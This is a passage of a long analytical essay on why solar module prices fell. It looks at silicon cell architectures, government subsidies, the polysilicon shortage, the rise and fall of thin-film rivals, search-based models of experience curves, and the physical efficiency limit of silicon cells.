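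Back-contact cells have all their metal on the rear, so none of it shades the front. Modules that combine this layout with TOPCon's contacts reached 24.1% efficiency in 2025, the highest of the main types ITRPV lists. ITRPV projects that back-contact cells of all kinds will take up to 28% of the market within a decade, while some forecasts in TaiyangNews' *Projected Market Shares Of Different Solar Cell Technologies* approach 40% by 2030.

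Such forecasts deserve caution. The 2017 roadmap predicted that Al-BSF would still have more than 10% of the market in 2027 and that PERC would have about 65%. Al-BSF was already down to about 10% in 2021, and PERC rose well past 65% but had collapsed by 2025. A year before that roadmap, China's solar industry association made a much better forecast of about 10% for Al-BSF and more than 75% for PERC by 2022. In pv magazine Australia's *Weekend read predicting the solar future* (2024), Matthew Wright, who worked on the comparison of roadmaps, said that industry changes "either happen overnight or get delayed or even disappear". Forecasters who extended the price trend didn't need to know which architecture would dominate.

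### The case for several paradigms

These histories give the stacked S-curve view considerable support. PERC went from a tenth of the market to almost nine-tenths in about six years, then lost most of that share in three. Vicari Stefani and colleagues report that Al-BSF fell similarly quickly, from 75% to 10% between 2018 and 2021, as PERC rose from 35% to over 80%. The two starting shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't both describe the same year, but the industry still replaced its main product too quickly for the change to look like a minor adjustment.

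Equipment lost value too. Manufacturers could have added two steps to their Al-BSF lines, but many built new PERC factories with cleaner rooms and faster machines, then shut the old lines down. At 150 million yuan per gigawatt, a new PERC line in 2022 cost about 2 US cents per watt of annual capacity. An owner who stopped using it in 2025 would have had only three years of production to recover that money, unless some of the machines could be reused in a TOPCon line.

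The strongest evidence is that each architecture has its own efficiency limit. The best Al-BSF cell reached 20.3%, and Vicari Stefani and colleagues put PERC's practical limit in mass production at about 24%. TOPCon and heterojunction might exceed 26%. Vicari Stefani and colleagues argue that commercial cells would need a new cell technology to keep gaining about half a percentage point of efficiency a year. Each architecture's efficiency rises towards its limit, and the next architecture then raises efficiency further, as the stacked account predicts.

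Even PERC fits Foster's account only partly. In that account, a new technology starts with worse performance and later overtakes the old one. PERC was more efficient from the start, and only its manufacturing cost held it back. It does fit the pattern if performance is measured by cost per watt, but the case for separate ceilings depends on measuring it by efficiency.

The evidence that know-how became obsolete is also weak. According to Palinginis, Kusterer and colleagues in *Pioneering the industrialization of PERC technology*, the German manufacturer SolarWorld helped pioneer the move from cast Al-BSF cells to single-crystal PERC, and its median PERC cell exceeded 22% efficiency by May 2018. The company then ceased operations while PERC was taking over the market, so outdated technical skills are unlikely to explain its failure. Vicari Stefani and colleagues point out that manufacturers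 could carry their know-how from Al-BSF to PERC and then to TOPCon because the production steps were similar. Heterojunction would have made much more of that experience irrelevant, and manufacturers adopted it slowly.

### One change of architecture compared with the trend

A switch can transform the market without having much effect on cost. According to ITRPV, PERC modules had an efficiency of 21.7% in 2025 and TOPCon modules had 23.5%. If a square metre of each costs the same to make, the ratio of their costs per watt is

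21.7 ÷ 23.5 = 0.923,

so TOPCon is about 8% cheaper. At a learning rate of 26%, the experience curve delivers the same reduction in

ln(0.923) ÷ ln(0.74) ≈ 0.26 of a doubling.

Cumulative shipments were 3,178 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a quarter of a doubling takes roughly 600 gigawatts, less than a year of shipments at the 2025 rate. An 8% cut is also only about half the typical yearly deviation of solar prices from their trend. The price record alone doesn't show when TOPCon replaced PERC.

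The assumption of equal cost per square metre slightly favours TOPCon, because its factories are more expensive. Based on the 2022 figures, the extra equipment adds about 0.1 US cents per watt when its cost is spread over five years. An 8% saving on a module priced at 9 cents per watt is about 0.7 cents, so most of the advantage remains.

Buyers may not see this saving in the price per watt. ITRPV found almost no difference between PERC and TOPCon prices at the end of 2025. Buyers benefit mainly through lower installation costs.

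Efficiency also rose within a single architecture. Lohmüller and colleagues report that the best PERC cells from Fraunhofer ISE's pilot line gained an average of 0.4 percentage points a year from 2007 to 2023. Four or five years at that rate would match the 1.8-point gap between PERC and TOPCon modules, though the comparison is rough because one figure is for cells and the other for modules.

But architecture mattered more than a single switch suggests, because PERC was approaching its limit and the gains from successive switches accumulate. The efficiency of commercial single-crystal modules rose from about 16% to more than 22% over the ten years to 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE. At equal cost per square metre, that increase would cut cost per watt by 27%.

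Cumulative installations grew by about 27% a year over the same period, which amounts to about 3.5 doublings. The experience curve implies a 65% fall in price for that much growth. On a log scale, higher efficiency accounts for about 30% of the fall. If efficiency had stayed at 16% and every other saving had still happened, the learning rate would have been about 19% instead of 26%.

That calculation probably overstates the contribution of new cell designs, because it attributes every gain in efficiency to them, including gains from better crystals and finer contacts. It suggests that without new designs, solar would have improved noticeably more slowly but kept getting cheaper.

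### How the answer depends on the level of description

In a photo caption comparing a solar installation from 1988 with a recent one, MIT News wrote that "the basic underlying technology is the same". That is true of the installations, but a manufacturer who has had to replace an aluminum back surface field (Al-BSF) production line could correctly say that the technology for making cells has changed.

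Kavlak and colleagues had the same difficulty deciding what to list as a separate innovation. Trancik, one of the study's authors, said in MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* that "you can always go to a deeper level" with innovations, down to how suppliers process raw materials. The cost equation gave the researchers a practical place to stop, but there is no equally natural one when deciding what counts as a paradigm.

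The table applies the three signs of a paradigm switch to each level of the product.

| What changed | New working principle or material? | Did equipment and know-how lose their value? | Did the trend jump, or did engineers change what they measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon module as a whole | No. A junction in a silicon wafer still produces the current. | Much equipment did. Basic know-how carried over. | No lasting jump. Cost per watt and efficiency remained the goals. |
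| Cast to single-crystal wafers | Same material, different way of growing it | Casting equipment lost its market. Crystal pulling was an established method. | No clear jump. Defects in the crystal mattered more. |
| Al-BSF to PERC | Same junction, new insulating layer at the back | Many old lines closed. Most production steps survived. | No clear jump. Crystal quality became more important. |
| PERC to TOPCon | Same basic principle, new rear contact and wafer type | PERC lines lost value. Much of the process carried over. | About 8% lower cost per watt, too small to stand out |
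| Slurry to diamond wire | Still a wire saw, but with fixed abrasive | Slurry equipment became obsolete. Etching had to change. | No clear jump. Sawing losses remained a target. |

The wafer-based silicon module persisted from the 1970s to 2025, while manufacturers repeatedly replaced the methods and designs within it. Whether this counts as one paradigm depends on the level of description. The module as a whole is one paradigm. Cell architectures could reasonably be counted as three paradigms in a decade, because each had its own efficiency ceiling and made some of the previous equipment obsolete. Counting saws or crystal types separately would give still more.

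Dosi and Nelson's example of vacuum tubes and transistors gives some guidance on the level at which to define a paradigm. No change within silicon was as large as replacing a vacuum with a solid crystal. Factories kept the wafer, the junction and the aim of reducing recombination, and much of the experience from one architecture helped with the next. By that standard, PERC and TOPCon are closer to new generations of transistor than to the replacement of the vacuum tube, and the solar record shows one paradigm lasting half a century. A theory that treats each new cell architecture as a paradigm can still explain the record, but it implies that a new paradigm may need only two extra production steps.

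## Subsidised demand and the thin-film rivals

Manufacturers could keep replacing their saws and cell architectures only because customers kept buying modules, but for most of solar's history few customers had an economic reason to buy them. In the 2022 Hear This Idea podcast interview *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, Nemet says the first contracts in which unsubsidised solar electricity undercut fossil fuels came in about 2018.

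Each doubling of cumulative production also costs more than the previous one. At a learning rate of 26%, each doubling takes twice as many modules as the last at 74% of the price, so the total cost rises by a factor of 2 × 0.74 = 1.48. Doubling the 0.3 megawatts installed by 1976 cost about $32 million at that year's price. Doubling the 3.1 gigawatts shipped by the end of 2003 would have cost roughly $12 billion, and doubling the 2025 total would cost almost $290 billion. A few specialised customers could pay for the early doublings, but the later ones needed much larger markets, which governments did a great deal to create.

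### From satellites to Chinese factories

Nemet interviewed 75 people in 18 countries for his history, *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019). He credits the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China with distinct contributions, each building on the earlier ones.

Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Satellites became its first important market a few years later. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, writes that solar cells could compete in space even when their electricity cost more than $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the American wholesale price. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American space programme and Department of Defense bought more than half of the world's solar cells.

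After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, the American government began funding research on solar power for use on the ground. Solar received less than 1% of the budget of Project Independence, President Nixon's energy programme, but this transformed a field of a few dozen people. From 1975 to 1985 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, ran a project to turn satellite cells into durable, affordable panels. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction* (Gambhir, Gross and Green, 2014) reports that the government bought only about 500 kilowatts of modules alongside the project. Over the project, efficiency rose from about 5% to 10% and production costs fell more than fivefold.

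The Reagan administration then cut the solar research budget by 90%. The industry survived on unsubsidised customers, including telephone companies and Japanese electronics makers that put tiny cells in calculators and watches. The largest solar installations are a billion times bigger than the smallest, according to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, so the industry could grow through a series of small markets before anyone built a power station.

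Japan created the first large market for household panels. In 1994 the government began paying half the cost of a rooftop system. It reduced that share to zero over ten years, and about 200,000 households signed up. MacroPolo (2021) reports that installation costs fell by more than 65% over the decade. Companies knew the schedule in advance, so they could build factories for future demand without relying on a subsidy that might suddenly end.

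Germany adopted a declining subsidy on a much larger scale. In the early 1990s, its tariff paid solar owners 90% of the retail price of electricity, which was too little to attract many buyers. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners a price well above the market rate for 20 years. The German market quadrupled in the first year, and the government strengthened the scheme in 2004. Households paid for it through their electricity bills, while heavy industry was largely exempt. Nemet's interviewer put the eventual cost at over $200 billion in today's money.

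The German market gave Chinese companies a reason to build factories. In 2001 a researcher who had trained at the University of New South Wales in Australia returned to China and raised $5 million to start Suntech in Wuxi. Its first production line could make 10 megawatts of modules a year, and the company added a 30-megawatt line about six months later. At each expansion it removed a step or automated a manual one. Suntech and its Chinese competitors sold to Germany and raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the New York Stock Exchange to buy more equipment.

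The Chinese government played little part until the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when other countries cut their subsidies. It then made roughly $30 billion to $40 billion available to keep manufacturers in business and introduced its own feed-in tariff. China has been the largest market since 2013 and had 49% of the world's cumulative installations by the end of 2024.

Nemet counts about 35 years in which governments did little with the technology, and thinks steadier support could have saved about half of that time. This is a historian's judgement, but it is consistent with Kavlak and colleagues' estimate that market-expanding policies account for about 60% of the cost decline.

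The subsidies that supported crystalline silicon were also available to its competitors. The German tariff paid for electricity regardless of the panel's material.

### The polysilicon shortage

Until the early 2000s, the solar industry bought its polysilicon, much of it surplus, from companies that mainly supplied chipmakers. German demand then outgrew this supply. Solar manufacturers used about 4,000 tonnes of polysilicon in 2000 and 30,000 tonnes in 2007, and producers couldn't build plants fast enough to keep up. The price rose from about $40 per kilogram early in the decade to more than $400 by 2008 for buyers without a long-term contract.

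Fraunhofer ISE's figures imply that modules needed 10 or 11 grams of polysilicon per watt in 2008. At $400 per kilogram, that silicon would have cost more than $4 per watt, while modules sold for about $3.50 per watt. Manufacturers can't have been paying this price for all their silicon, but any company that wanted to expand beyond its supply contracts faced it.

Module prices stopped falling and rose for a few years. Nemet roughly estimates that more expensive materials caused half of the increase. Subsidised buyers' willingness to pay more probably caused the rest.

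The shortage works as a natural experiment because crystalline silicon's main material became ten times more expensive for reasons unrelated to any improvement in rival technologies. Crystalline silicon kept growing anyway, which suggests that its market position did not depend on cheap leftovers from chipmakers. In solar plants larger than 200 kilowatts, its annual installations rose from 453 megawatts in 2007 to 2,364 in 2008, according to *Rise of thin-film technologies*. The most successful rival material reached 190 megawatts.

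The polysilicon shortage was an imperfect experiment. Generous tariffs let silicon manufacturers pass much of the extra cost on to buyers, so the shortage hurt them less than it would have in an ordinary market. It was also brief compared with the time needed to develop a new kind of solar cell. High prices attracted new polysilicon producers, who built plants specifically for solar customers, and by 2014 the price had fallen to about $20 per kilogram, half its level before the shortage.

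### The expected successors

A thin-film manufacturer deposits a light-absorbing layer a few micrometres thick, usually on glass, instead of growing and slicing a crystal. Harold McMaster, the glass entrepreneur behind the company that became First Solar, reasoned in the early 1980s that a large solar panel was essentially a sheet of glass with an unusual coating. A factory could make such panels in a fast, continuous process with about one-hundredth of the semiconductor material used in crystalline panels.

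Thin film was much closer to a paradigm switch than any change in silicon cell architecture was. Thin-film producers needed no ingots, wafers or saws, and most of their machines had no use in a wafer factory.

The shortage made thin films look like the obvious successor. Greentech Media's *The Future of Thin Film*, written in 2010, counts 46 companies that entered the business between 2004 and 2008. Private investors had put in nearly $3 billion by the end of 2009, according to Greentech Media's *Thin Film Manufacturing Prospects in the Sub-Dollar-Per-Watt Market*. *Thin Film CIGS and CdTe Photovoltaic Technologies* reports that thin films' share of the United States market rose from less than 10% in 2003 to about 44% in 2006.

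Forecasters expected thin film's market share to keep growing. Semiconductor Today's *Thin film to take 28% of PV market by 2012* (2008) reports a forecast by the consultancy Lux Research. In 2010, when silicon was cheap again, Greentech Media still gave a low estimate of 21% for 2012 and a high estimate of 30%.

Worldwide, the thin-film share had risen from 3% in 2001 to 12% in 2007, and it peaked at about 18% in 2009. Nemet said in the 2022 interview that it had never exceeded 10%, which is inconsistent with these market figures. The table shows how the market changed after the peak. Its silicon figures for 2009 and 2011 are calculated from thin-film output and market share, and its 2024 column is from Fraunhofer ISE.

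| | 2009 | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-film output, gigawatts | 2.0 | 3.7 | 16 |
| Thin-film share | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| Crystalline silicon output, gigawatts | about 9 | about 30 | 687 |

Thin-film production grew eightfold over these fifteen years, while crystalline silicon production grew about 75-fold. Thin film's growth of about 15% a year would still count as success in most industries.

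### Amorphous silicon, CIGS and cadmium telluride

Three thin-film materials reached the market, and the fall in silicon prices affected them very differently. In a 2010 industry review, *Despite multiple challenges, the maturing thin-film PV sector looks set to increase market share*, Mehta calculated what each type of module was worth to a buyer. The price of 14%-efficient Chinese crystalline silicon modules fell from $3.50 per watt in late 2008 to $2.25 nine months later. Less efficient modules had to sell for less per watt, because the buyer needed more land, mounting hardware and labour for the same power.

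If these costs come to B dollars per square metre, the discount per watt is

discount = (B ÷ 1,000) × (1/η − 1/η₀),

where η is the efficiency of the thin-film module and η₀ that of the silicon module.

Amorphous silicon, the material in solar calculators, has no regular crystal structure. It was the easiest thin film to start making, because equipment suppliers sold complete production lines, and dozens of companies bought them. But the simplest modules were only 6% efficient. Mehta put their value at $1.32 per watt in late 2009, a discount of $0.93. Most producers had been spending more than $2.00 per watt to make them.

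In the formula, a discount of $0.93 implies that B was about $98 per square metre. With the same B, a 6% module would have been worth nothing once silicon modules fell below $0.93, so cutting factory costs could not have made these modules competitive. Silicon prices dropped below $1 by 2012. Cheaper installation would have reduced the discount somewhat, but silicon modules were also becoming more efficient, which increased it.

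CIGS, a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, looked more promising. The best commercial CIGS modules had reached 12.6% efficiency by 2010, not far below the 14.3% of ordinary multicrystalline silicon, but they were hard to make reliably in large numbers. Companies had expected volume production in 2007 and again in 2008, but problems with yield and production speed delayed it, and all CIGS producers together made only 156 megawatts in 2009.

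Solyndra, a Californian company, made about 30 of those megawatts. It coated glass tubes instead of flat sheets and sold its panels for large commercial roofs. Its $535 million loan was the first in the American Department of Energy's guarantee programme. Solyndra closed its older factory in late 2010 because its costs were too high, then declared bankruptcy in 2011 and defaulted on the loan.

First Solar, which made cadmium telluride modules, was the one large success. It shipped its first commercial modules in 2002, almost twenty years after McMaster began the work. In 2009 it made more than a gigawatt and became the world's largest module producer in any technology, while all other cadmium telluride companies together made 5 megawatts. Its manufacturing cost was $0.87 per watt in mid-2009, when Mehta's method valued a 10% efficient cadmium telluride module at about $2.00 per watt. First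 Solar could therefore absorb a fall in silicon prices that left amorphous silicon producers selling at a loss.

Even First Solar had to offer German customers rebates in 2009, and by 2012 it had closed its German factory, idled capacity in Malaysia and abandoned plans for Vietnam.

### Why silicon kept the market

Silicon manufacturers had a head start because they borrowed methods from the chip industry and could draw on decades of research into the material. But thin-film companies could also borrow methods, from glassmakers and makers of flat-panel displays. Silicon's connection with chipmakers also caused the shortage, since the solar industry had relied on their suppliers. The head start explains silicon's lead in 1980 better than it explains why that lead grew after 2009, when much of the industry's equipment and polysilicon came from specialised solar suppliers.

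Efficiency explains the failure of amorphous silicon well, but it explains less of what happened to cadmium telluride, whose discount in late 2009 was only about $0.25 per watt. First Solar's cadmium telluride modules also improved faster in relative terms than its competitors' silicon modules. Their efficiency rose from about 11% in 2010 to 19% in 2024, while commercial silicon reached 22%.

Scale is a better explanation for the period after 2009. Between 2009 and 2011 thin-film output nearly doubled, while silicon output more than tripled. Goodrich and co-workers, cited by Gambhir and colleagues, found that Chinese modules were cheaper than American ones in 2012 mainly because large producers paid less for materials and equipment. A thin-film company with its own process and custom-built machines couldn't get the same discounts.

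Small companies also had trouble borrowing. A module warranty lasts 20 to 25 years, and banks wanted evidence that both the panel and its maker would last that long. Crystalline silicon plants from the mid-1980s were still working as expected, but CIGS didn't have even five years of widespread operating data. Many banks therefore refused to finance thin-film projects after the credit crisis, so most producers could sell only a few megawatts a month and never reached the volume at which their costs would have fallen.

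Chinese government support is harder to assess. The $30 billion to $40 billion that Nemet mentions is about thirty times what the American loan programme provided to thin-film manufacturers ($1.1 billion out of nearly $1.3 billion for all solar manufacturing). The Chinese money kept silicon producers expanding when private lenders would have let many of them fail. But silicon modules had already fallen to $2.25 by the third quarter of 2009, before factories built with most of that money could have affected the price. The support probably made the thin-film defeat more complete without starting it.

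Since then, China's control of the supply chain has made it very hard for a new material to compete. Chinese companies make about 80% of the world's modules and more than 95% of its ingots and wafers. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, warns that the cheap modules from this subsidised expansion may have had drawbacks as well as benefits.

### Lock-in and the case for a different winner

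Economists use the term "lock-in" for cases where a technology stays dominant because it became popular early, even if another might have been better with the same investment. W. Brian Arthur made the idea well known. Lock-in depends on increasing returns, meaning that each sale makes the next one easier or cheaper. The experience curve and the banks' preference for proven modules are both sources of increasing returns.

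Subsidies for solar electricity in general can strengthen this effect. Gambhir and colleagues describe interviews by Hoppmann and co-workers (2013) with companies and experts in Europe, China, Japan and the United States. As subsidised markets boomed between 2004 and 2010, companies spent more on research in total but less as a share of revenue. Managers concentrated on expanding production, and equipment makers on the mature technology. The effect was clearest among crystalline silicon companies.

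The best evidence that thin films might have won with equal scale comes from the early costs of First Solar, which makes cadmium telluride modules. It sold 504 megawatts in 2008 and about a gigawatt in 2009. Allowing a few hundred megawatts for earlier years, it had made roughly 2.5 gigawatts in total by mid-2010, when its cost was down to $0.76 per watt. The whole solar industry, which was nearly all crystalline silicon, reached that total in about 2003. Its modules had cost $4.08 per watt in 2001 and probably still cost more than $3 in 2003. At about the same cumulative production, cadmium telluride modules cost roughly a quarter as much per watt.

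A large enough lead in production could cancel that advantage. If both technologies follow experience curves with the same exponent b, their costs are equal when silicon's cumulative production is larger by a factor of

4^(1/b).

A learning rate of 26% corresponds to a b of about 0.43, which gives a factor of 25. In 2024, silicon output was 43 times thin-film output. On these assumptions, silicon could have started with a large disadvantage and still become cheaper through volume alone, which would be consistent with lock-in.

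The calculation favours cadmium telluride in two ways. Because First Solar reached 2.5 gigawatts about seven years later than the silicon industry did, it could use better machines and sell into a market that German subsidies had already created. The calculation also assumes equal learning rates, which is doubtful. First Solar's cost fell by 13% in the year to mid-2010 while its cumulative production nearly doubled, which implies a learning rate of about 13%.

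That difference is large enough to reverse the result. Growing from 2.5 gigawatts to the 3,178 that the whole industry had shipped by 2025 takes about ten doublings. A learning rate of 26% would bring cadmium telluride from $0.76 per watt down to about 3 cents, far below the actual silicon price of 9 cents. At 13%, it would cost about 18 cents. One year of data from one company is too little to show which rate would have applied. Tellurium, which is far rarer than silicon, might also have become a constraint. Greentech Media listed price spikes as a risk in 2010, when the industry was hundreds of times smaller than the one in this calculation.

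First Solar's survival shows that cadmium telluride was technically viable. The company made nearly all of the 16 gigawatts of thin-film modules in Fraunhofer ISE's 2024 figure, so its output has grown about fifteenfold since 2009. PV Tech's *Thin-film PV should now be as simple as ABCD* argues that management and business plans mattered more than material, and that First Solar might have done just as well with CIGS. If so, the bankruptcies of other thin-film companies are weak evidence against their materials.

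First Solar's survival doesn't prove that it could match Chinese costs, however. It has long had factories and a large project business in the United States, where buyers in 2025 were paying more than twice the world price for modules, so a company can do well there without being the world's cheapest producer.

Nemet isn't very worried about lock-in. He argues that choosing a dominant design brings the benefits of standardisation and scale, and that research on thin films and other materials gives the industry alternatives if silicon stops improving. Laboratory research on an alternative is cheap, but bringing one to market is much harder once the incumbent is large, as the thin-film companies of 2009 found.

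The solar industry therefore had an alternative to wafers, backed by several billion dollars, and one of its producers was briefly the largest in the world. Silicon won because its costs fell faster. This is good evidence that an old paradigm can keep improving under pressure from a new one. It is much weaker evidence that the cost decline depended on silicon, because First Solar was already making thin-film modules for $0.76 per watt in 2010. If silicon had stalled that year, module prices would probably have kept falling for some time, and the history would look like an ordinary case of one technology replacing another.

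## Theories of steady improvement and the physical limits of silicon

Silicon kept getting cheaper after 2010, but neither the price records nor the cost models explain why the decline was so regular. Several theories of technical progress that treat engineering as trial and error show how a long run of small improvements can produce an experience curve, and when the curve should start to bend.

### How random search produces an experience curve

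Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, derived the curve from a random search among a fixed set of possible methods. In the simplest version, a manufacturer keeps trying new methods and adopts one only if it is cheaper than the current method. Costs run from 0 for the best conceivable method to 1 for the worst. The chance that a single trial finds a cost below c is

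c^k,

where k measures how rare cheap methods are. If k is 1, all costs are equally likely. If k is 3, only one trial in a thousand finds a method that costs less than a tenth of the maximum.

After n trials, the manufacturer should have come across about n × c^k methods cheaper than c. The cheapest so far will cost roughly the value of c at which that number equals one:

n × c^k = 1, so c = n^(−1/k).

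If the number of trials grows in proportion to cumulative production, the result is Wright's law with an exponent of 1/k. A 26% learning rate means an exponent of 0.43, so k is about 2.3.

With that k, a successful trial cuts the cost by 30% on average, however cheap the process already is. But success becomes rarer as the cost falls. One trial in 200 succeeds when the cost is a tenth of the maximum, and one in 40,000 when it is a hundredth. To halve the cost, the manufacturer has to multiply the total number of trials by about five.

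Returns to effort therefore diminish from the beginning, but progress never plateaus. If trials increase by 37% a year, as solar's cumulative production did for decades, cost falls by about 13% a year. In this model, the trend can continue without new paradigms as long as effort keeps growing exponentially.

Nobody has counted the trials, so their link to production is an assumption. If the number of trials grew only with the square root of cumulative production, a k of 1.15 would give the same learning rate. The model also treats the whole process as one item that the manufacturer replaces all at once, but a solar module has many parts and production steps.

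### Parts that depend on one another

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009; journal version 2011), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended the search to technologies with many components. Jessika Trancik, who also worked on the solar cost models, co-wrote the paper. In each trial, the model picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and for every component it affects. It keeps the new costs only if their total is lower.

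Suppose each component costs a tenth of its maximum, and each trial draws a new cost at random, with all values up to the maximum equally likely. A component that affects nothing else improves in one trial out of ten. If changing it also changes the costs of two others, the three new costs must total less than 0.3 times the maximum to be an improvement. The probability of that is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about one in 220.

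If every change affects d components, including the one that engineers set out to change, cost eventually falls as

n^(−1/(k × d)).

With k equal to 1, the learning rate is 50% for independent components and about 21% when d is 3. The number of components doesn't affect this rate, although a technology with more of them takes longer to reach it. Solar's learning rate of 26% requires k × d to be about 2.3. Its components could be easy to improve but somewhat interdependent, or independent but harder to improve, and we can't tell which from the learning rate alone.

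In real designs, components differ in how many others they affect. The components that are slowest to improve then make up a growing share of the total cost and limit how fast the whole technology improves. If only one component is the bottleneck, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply. If several components are equally slow, their individual jumps average out and progress looks steady. The same search process can therefore produce either a smooth experience curve or the steps and plateaus that Sood and Tellis described.

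Module production seems to suit steady improvement. Companies sell polysilicon, wafers, cells and modules as separate products, so a polysilicon producer can use less electricity without requiring any change from a cell maker. Kavlak and colleagues also found that no single variable caused as much as a quarter of the cost decline, as we would expect without a dominant bottleneck. But the steps aren't fully independent. Diamond wire saws required new etching chemistry, and thinner wafers break more easily. Wind turbines seem to have a more serious conflict, since they became harder to install as they grew.

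### How well researchers have tested the theory

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, ran the first empirical test of whether entangled designs improve more slowly. Ideally they would have used engineers' charts of which parts of a design affect which others, but they found only one for a technology whose rate of improvement was known, so they counted words in patents instead.

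Researchers read 60 patents on solar power, batteries and three other technologies, and chose six terms, such as "prevent", "overcome" and "undesirable", that usually signalled a conflict within the design. They then counted these terms in about 100 highly cited patents for each of 27 technologies. Relative to their length, aircraft patents contained the most of these terms and CT scanner patents the fewest. Technologies with fewer of the terms tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the yearly rate of improvement and the inverse of the term count.

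This moderately supports the theory. The correlation accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates, and the word count may partly reflect how patents in different fields are written. Basnet and Magee also measured improvement per year, whereas McNerney and colleagues predict improvement per trial. An industry that expanded its research quickly would improve faster per year even if its design were no simpler. The test doesn't show whether costs follow a power law, or how much the parts of a solar module depend on one another.

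McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that engineers learn from earlier designs and from science rather than searching at random. Their model also assumes that the connections between components never change. In an earlier paper, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Basnet and Magee objected that such models leave out the exchange between science and technology.

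Evenson and Kislev (1976) had already included science in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, in which applied research searches a given distribution of possibilities and basic research shifts that distribution. The discovery that gallium could replace boron in wafers would count as a small shift. It gave manufacturers better options without changing how a solar cell works, so an industry can use new science without leaving its paradigm.

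### What a cost floor does to the curve

The most important assumption in these models is that costs can approach zero. If no method can cost less than some floor F, only the part of the cost above F follows the power law. A 26% learning rate then becomes

26% × (1 − F ÷ C),

where C is the current cost per watt. The table shows the effect of a floor of 3 cents, a value chosen only for illustration.

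| Cost per watt | Learning rate with a 3-cent floor |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 25% |
| $0.30 | 23% |
| $0.09 | 17% |
| $0.06 | 13% |
| $0.04 | 7% |

Until about 2012, modules cost more than a dollar per watt, and such a floor would have lowered the learning rate by less than one percentage point, which would have been hard to detect. The long straight line in the price record is therefore weak evidence that prices can keep falling at the same rate from 9 cents per watt. Recent prices are also weak evidence, because sales below cost could hide a slowdown in cost reduction. Muth wrote that his theory could explain several patterns, including an eventual end to cost reduction.

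To find out how close the floor is, we have to look at the physics of the cell and the materials in the module.

### The efficiency limit of a silicon cell

A photon needs about 1.1 electronvolts of energy to free an electron in silicon. Infrared photons with less energy produce no current. Photons with more energy free an electron, but the surplus turns into heat. Together, these two losses waste about half of the energy in sunlight.

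Even a perfect cell loses some of its freed electrons to recombination, because any material that absorbs light also emits it. The Shockley–Queisser limit, which includes this loss, is a maximum efficiency of 33.7% for a cell made of a single ideal material.

Silicon's limit is lower because of Auger recombination, in which an electron falls back and passes its energy to another electron, which then loses it as heat. Silicon absorbs and emits light weakly, so its cells have to be fairly thick and electrons have more opportunity to be lost this way. According to *Maximum efficiencies and performance limiting factors* (2019), Auger recombination limits the voltage of silicon cells, which makes silicon unusual among solar materials.

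Richter and co-workers calculated a limit of 29.4% in *Reassessment of the limiting efficiency for crystalline silicon solar cells* (2013). Their ideal cell is 110 micrometres thick, with no metal shading its front. Each square centimetre can supply up to 43.3 milliamps, and the voltage can reach 0.761 volts. A cell can't deliver its maximum current and voltage at the same time, so we multiply by a "fill factor" of 0.892:

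43.3 × 0.761 × 0.892 = 29.4 milliwatts,

out of the 100 milliwatts of test light that fall on the square centimetre.

A thicker cell absorbs more light but loses more electrons to Auger recombination. *Towards the efficiency limits of silicon solar cells* (2015) shows that even very thick cells need a surface that scatters light and traps it inside the silicon. The best thickness also varies with climate. Ziar calculates in *A global statistical assessment of designing silicon-based solar cells for geographical markets* that the optimum cell for Australia is half as thick as the one for Europe.

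Niewelt and Steinhauser later measured Auger recombination more accurately and also calculated a limit of 29.4%, within 0.1 percentage points of other recent estimates. All of these calculations assume a standard model of light trapping. *Beyond Lambertian light trapping for large-area silicon solar cells* (2021) describes finely patterned surfaces that could trap more light and, in theory, raise the efficiency of very thin cells to about 31%, only a percentage point or two above the standard limit.

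Laboratory silicon cells are already close to the 29.4% efficiency limit. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi raised the efficiency record from 28.04% in January 2026 to 28.13% in April and 28.29% in September (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). The September cell produces 96% of the power that the limit allows.

Modules have more room for improvement. The frame and the gaps between cells take up area, and mass-produced cells are less efficient than laboratory ones. According to LONGi (2026), the best silicon module has reached an efficiency of 26.4%, and the company's best mass-produced series was at 25% in April. Typical TOPCon modules were at 23.5% in 2025.

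If a typical module could reach the 29.4% limit with no change in its cost per square metre, its cost per watt would fall by

1 − (23.5 ÷ 29.4) = 20%.

On a 26% experience curve, that gain is equivalent to about three-quarters of a doubling in cumulative production, or three years of shipments at the 2025 rate. A module can't reach the limit for an ideal cell, so the real gain will be smaller. ITRPV projects that silicon modules will reach 26.3% in ten years, which would cut cost per watt by 11%.

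If shipments stayed at their 2025 level for those ten years, the experience curve implies that prices would fall by about 40%. On a log scale, higher efficiency would account for 22% of that fall, close to its share of the decline from 1980 to 2012. The efficiency limit therefore doesn't imply an immediate break in the trend, but as in the past, most of the decline would have to come from a lower cost per square metre.

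### Silicon, silver and glass

At 9 cents per watt and 23.5% efficiency, a square metre of module sells for about $21. That price has to cover the glass, frame, silicon, silver and plastics, and the work of making them into a module.

Using less silicon would no longer save much money. Manufacturers use about 2 grams per watt today, while an ideal cell 110 micrometres thick contains about 0.87 grams. ITRPV expects usage to fall to between 1.3 and 1.4 grams in ten years, as TOPCon wafers become thinner than 120 micrometres and saws waste 36 micrometres per wafer instead of 49. At the May 2024 polysilicon price of $4.40 per kilogram, that reduction would save about 0.3 cents per watt. Manufacturers could avoid sawing losses by growing wafers directly at their final thickness, but ITRPV expects such wafers to have less than 1% of the market in 2036.

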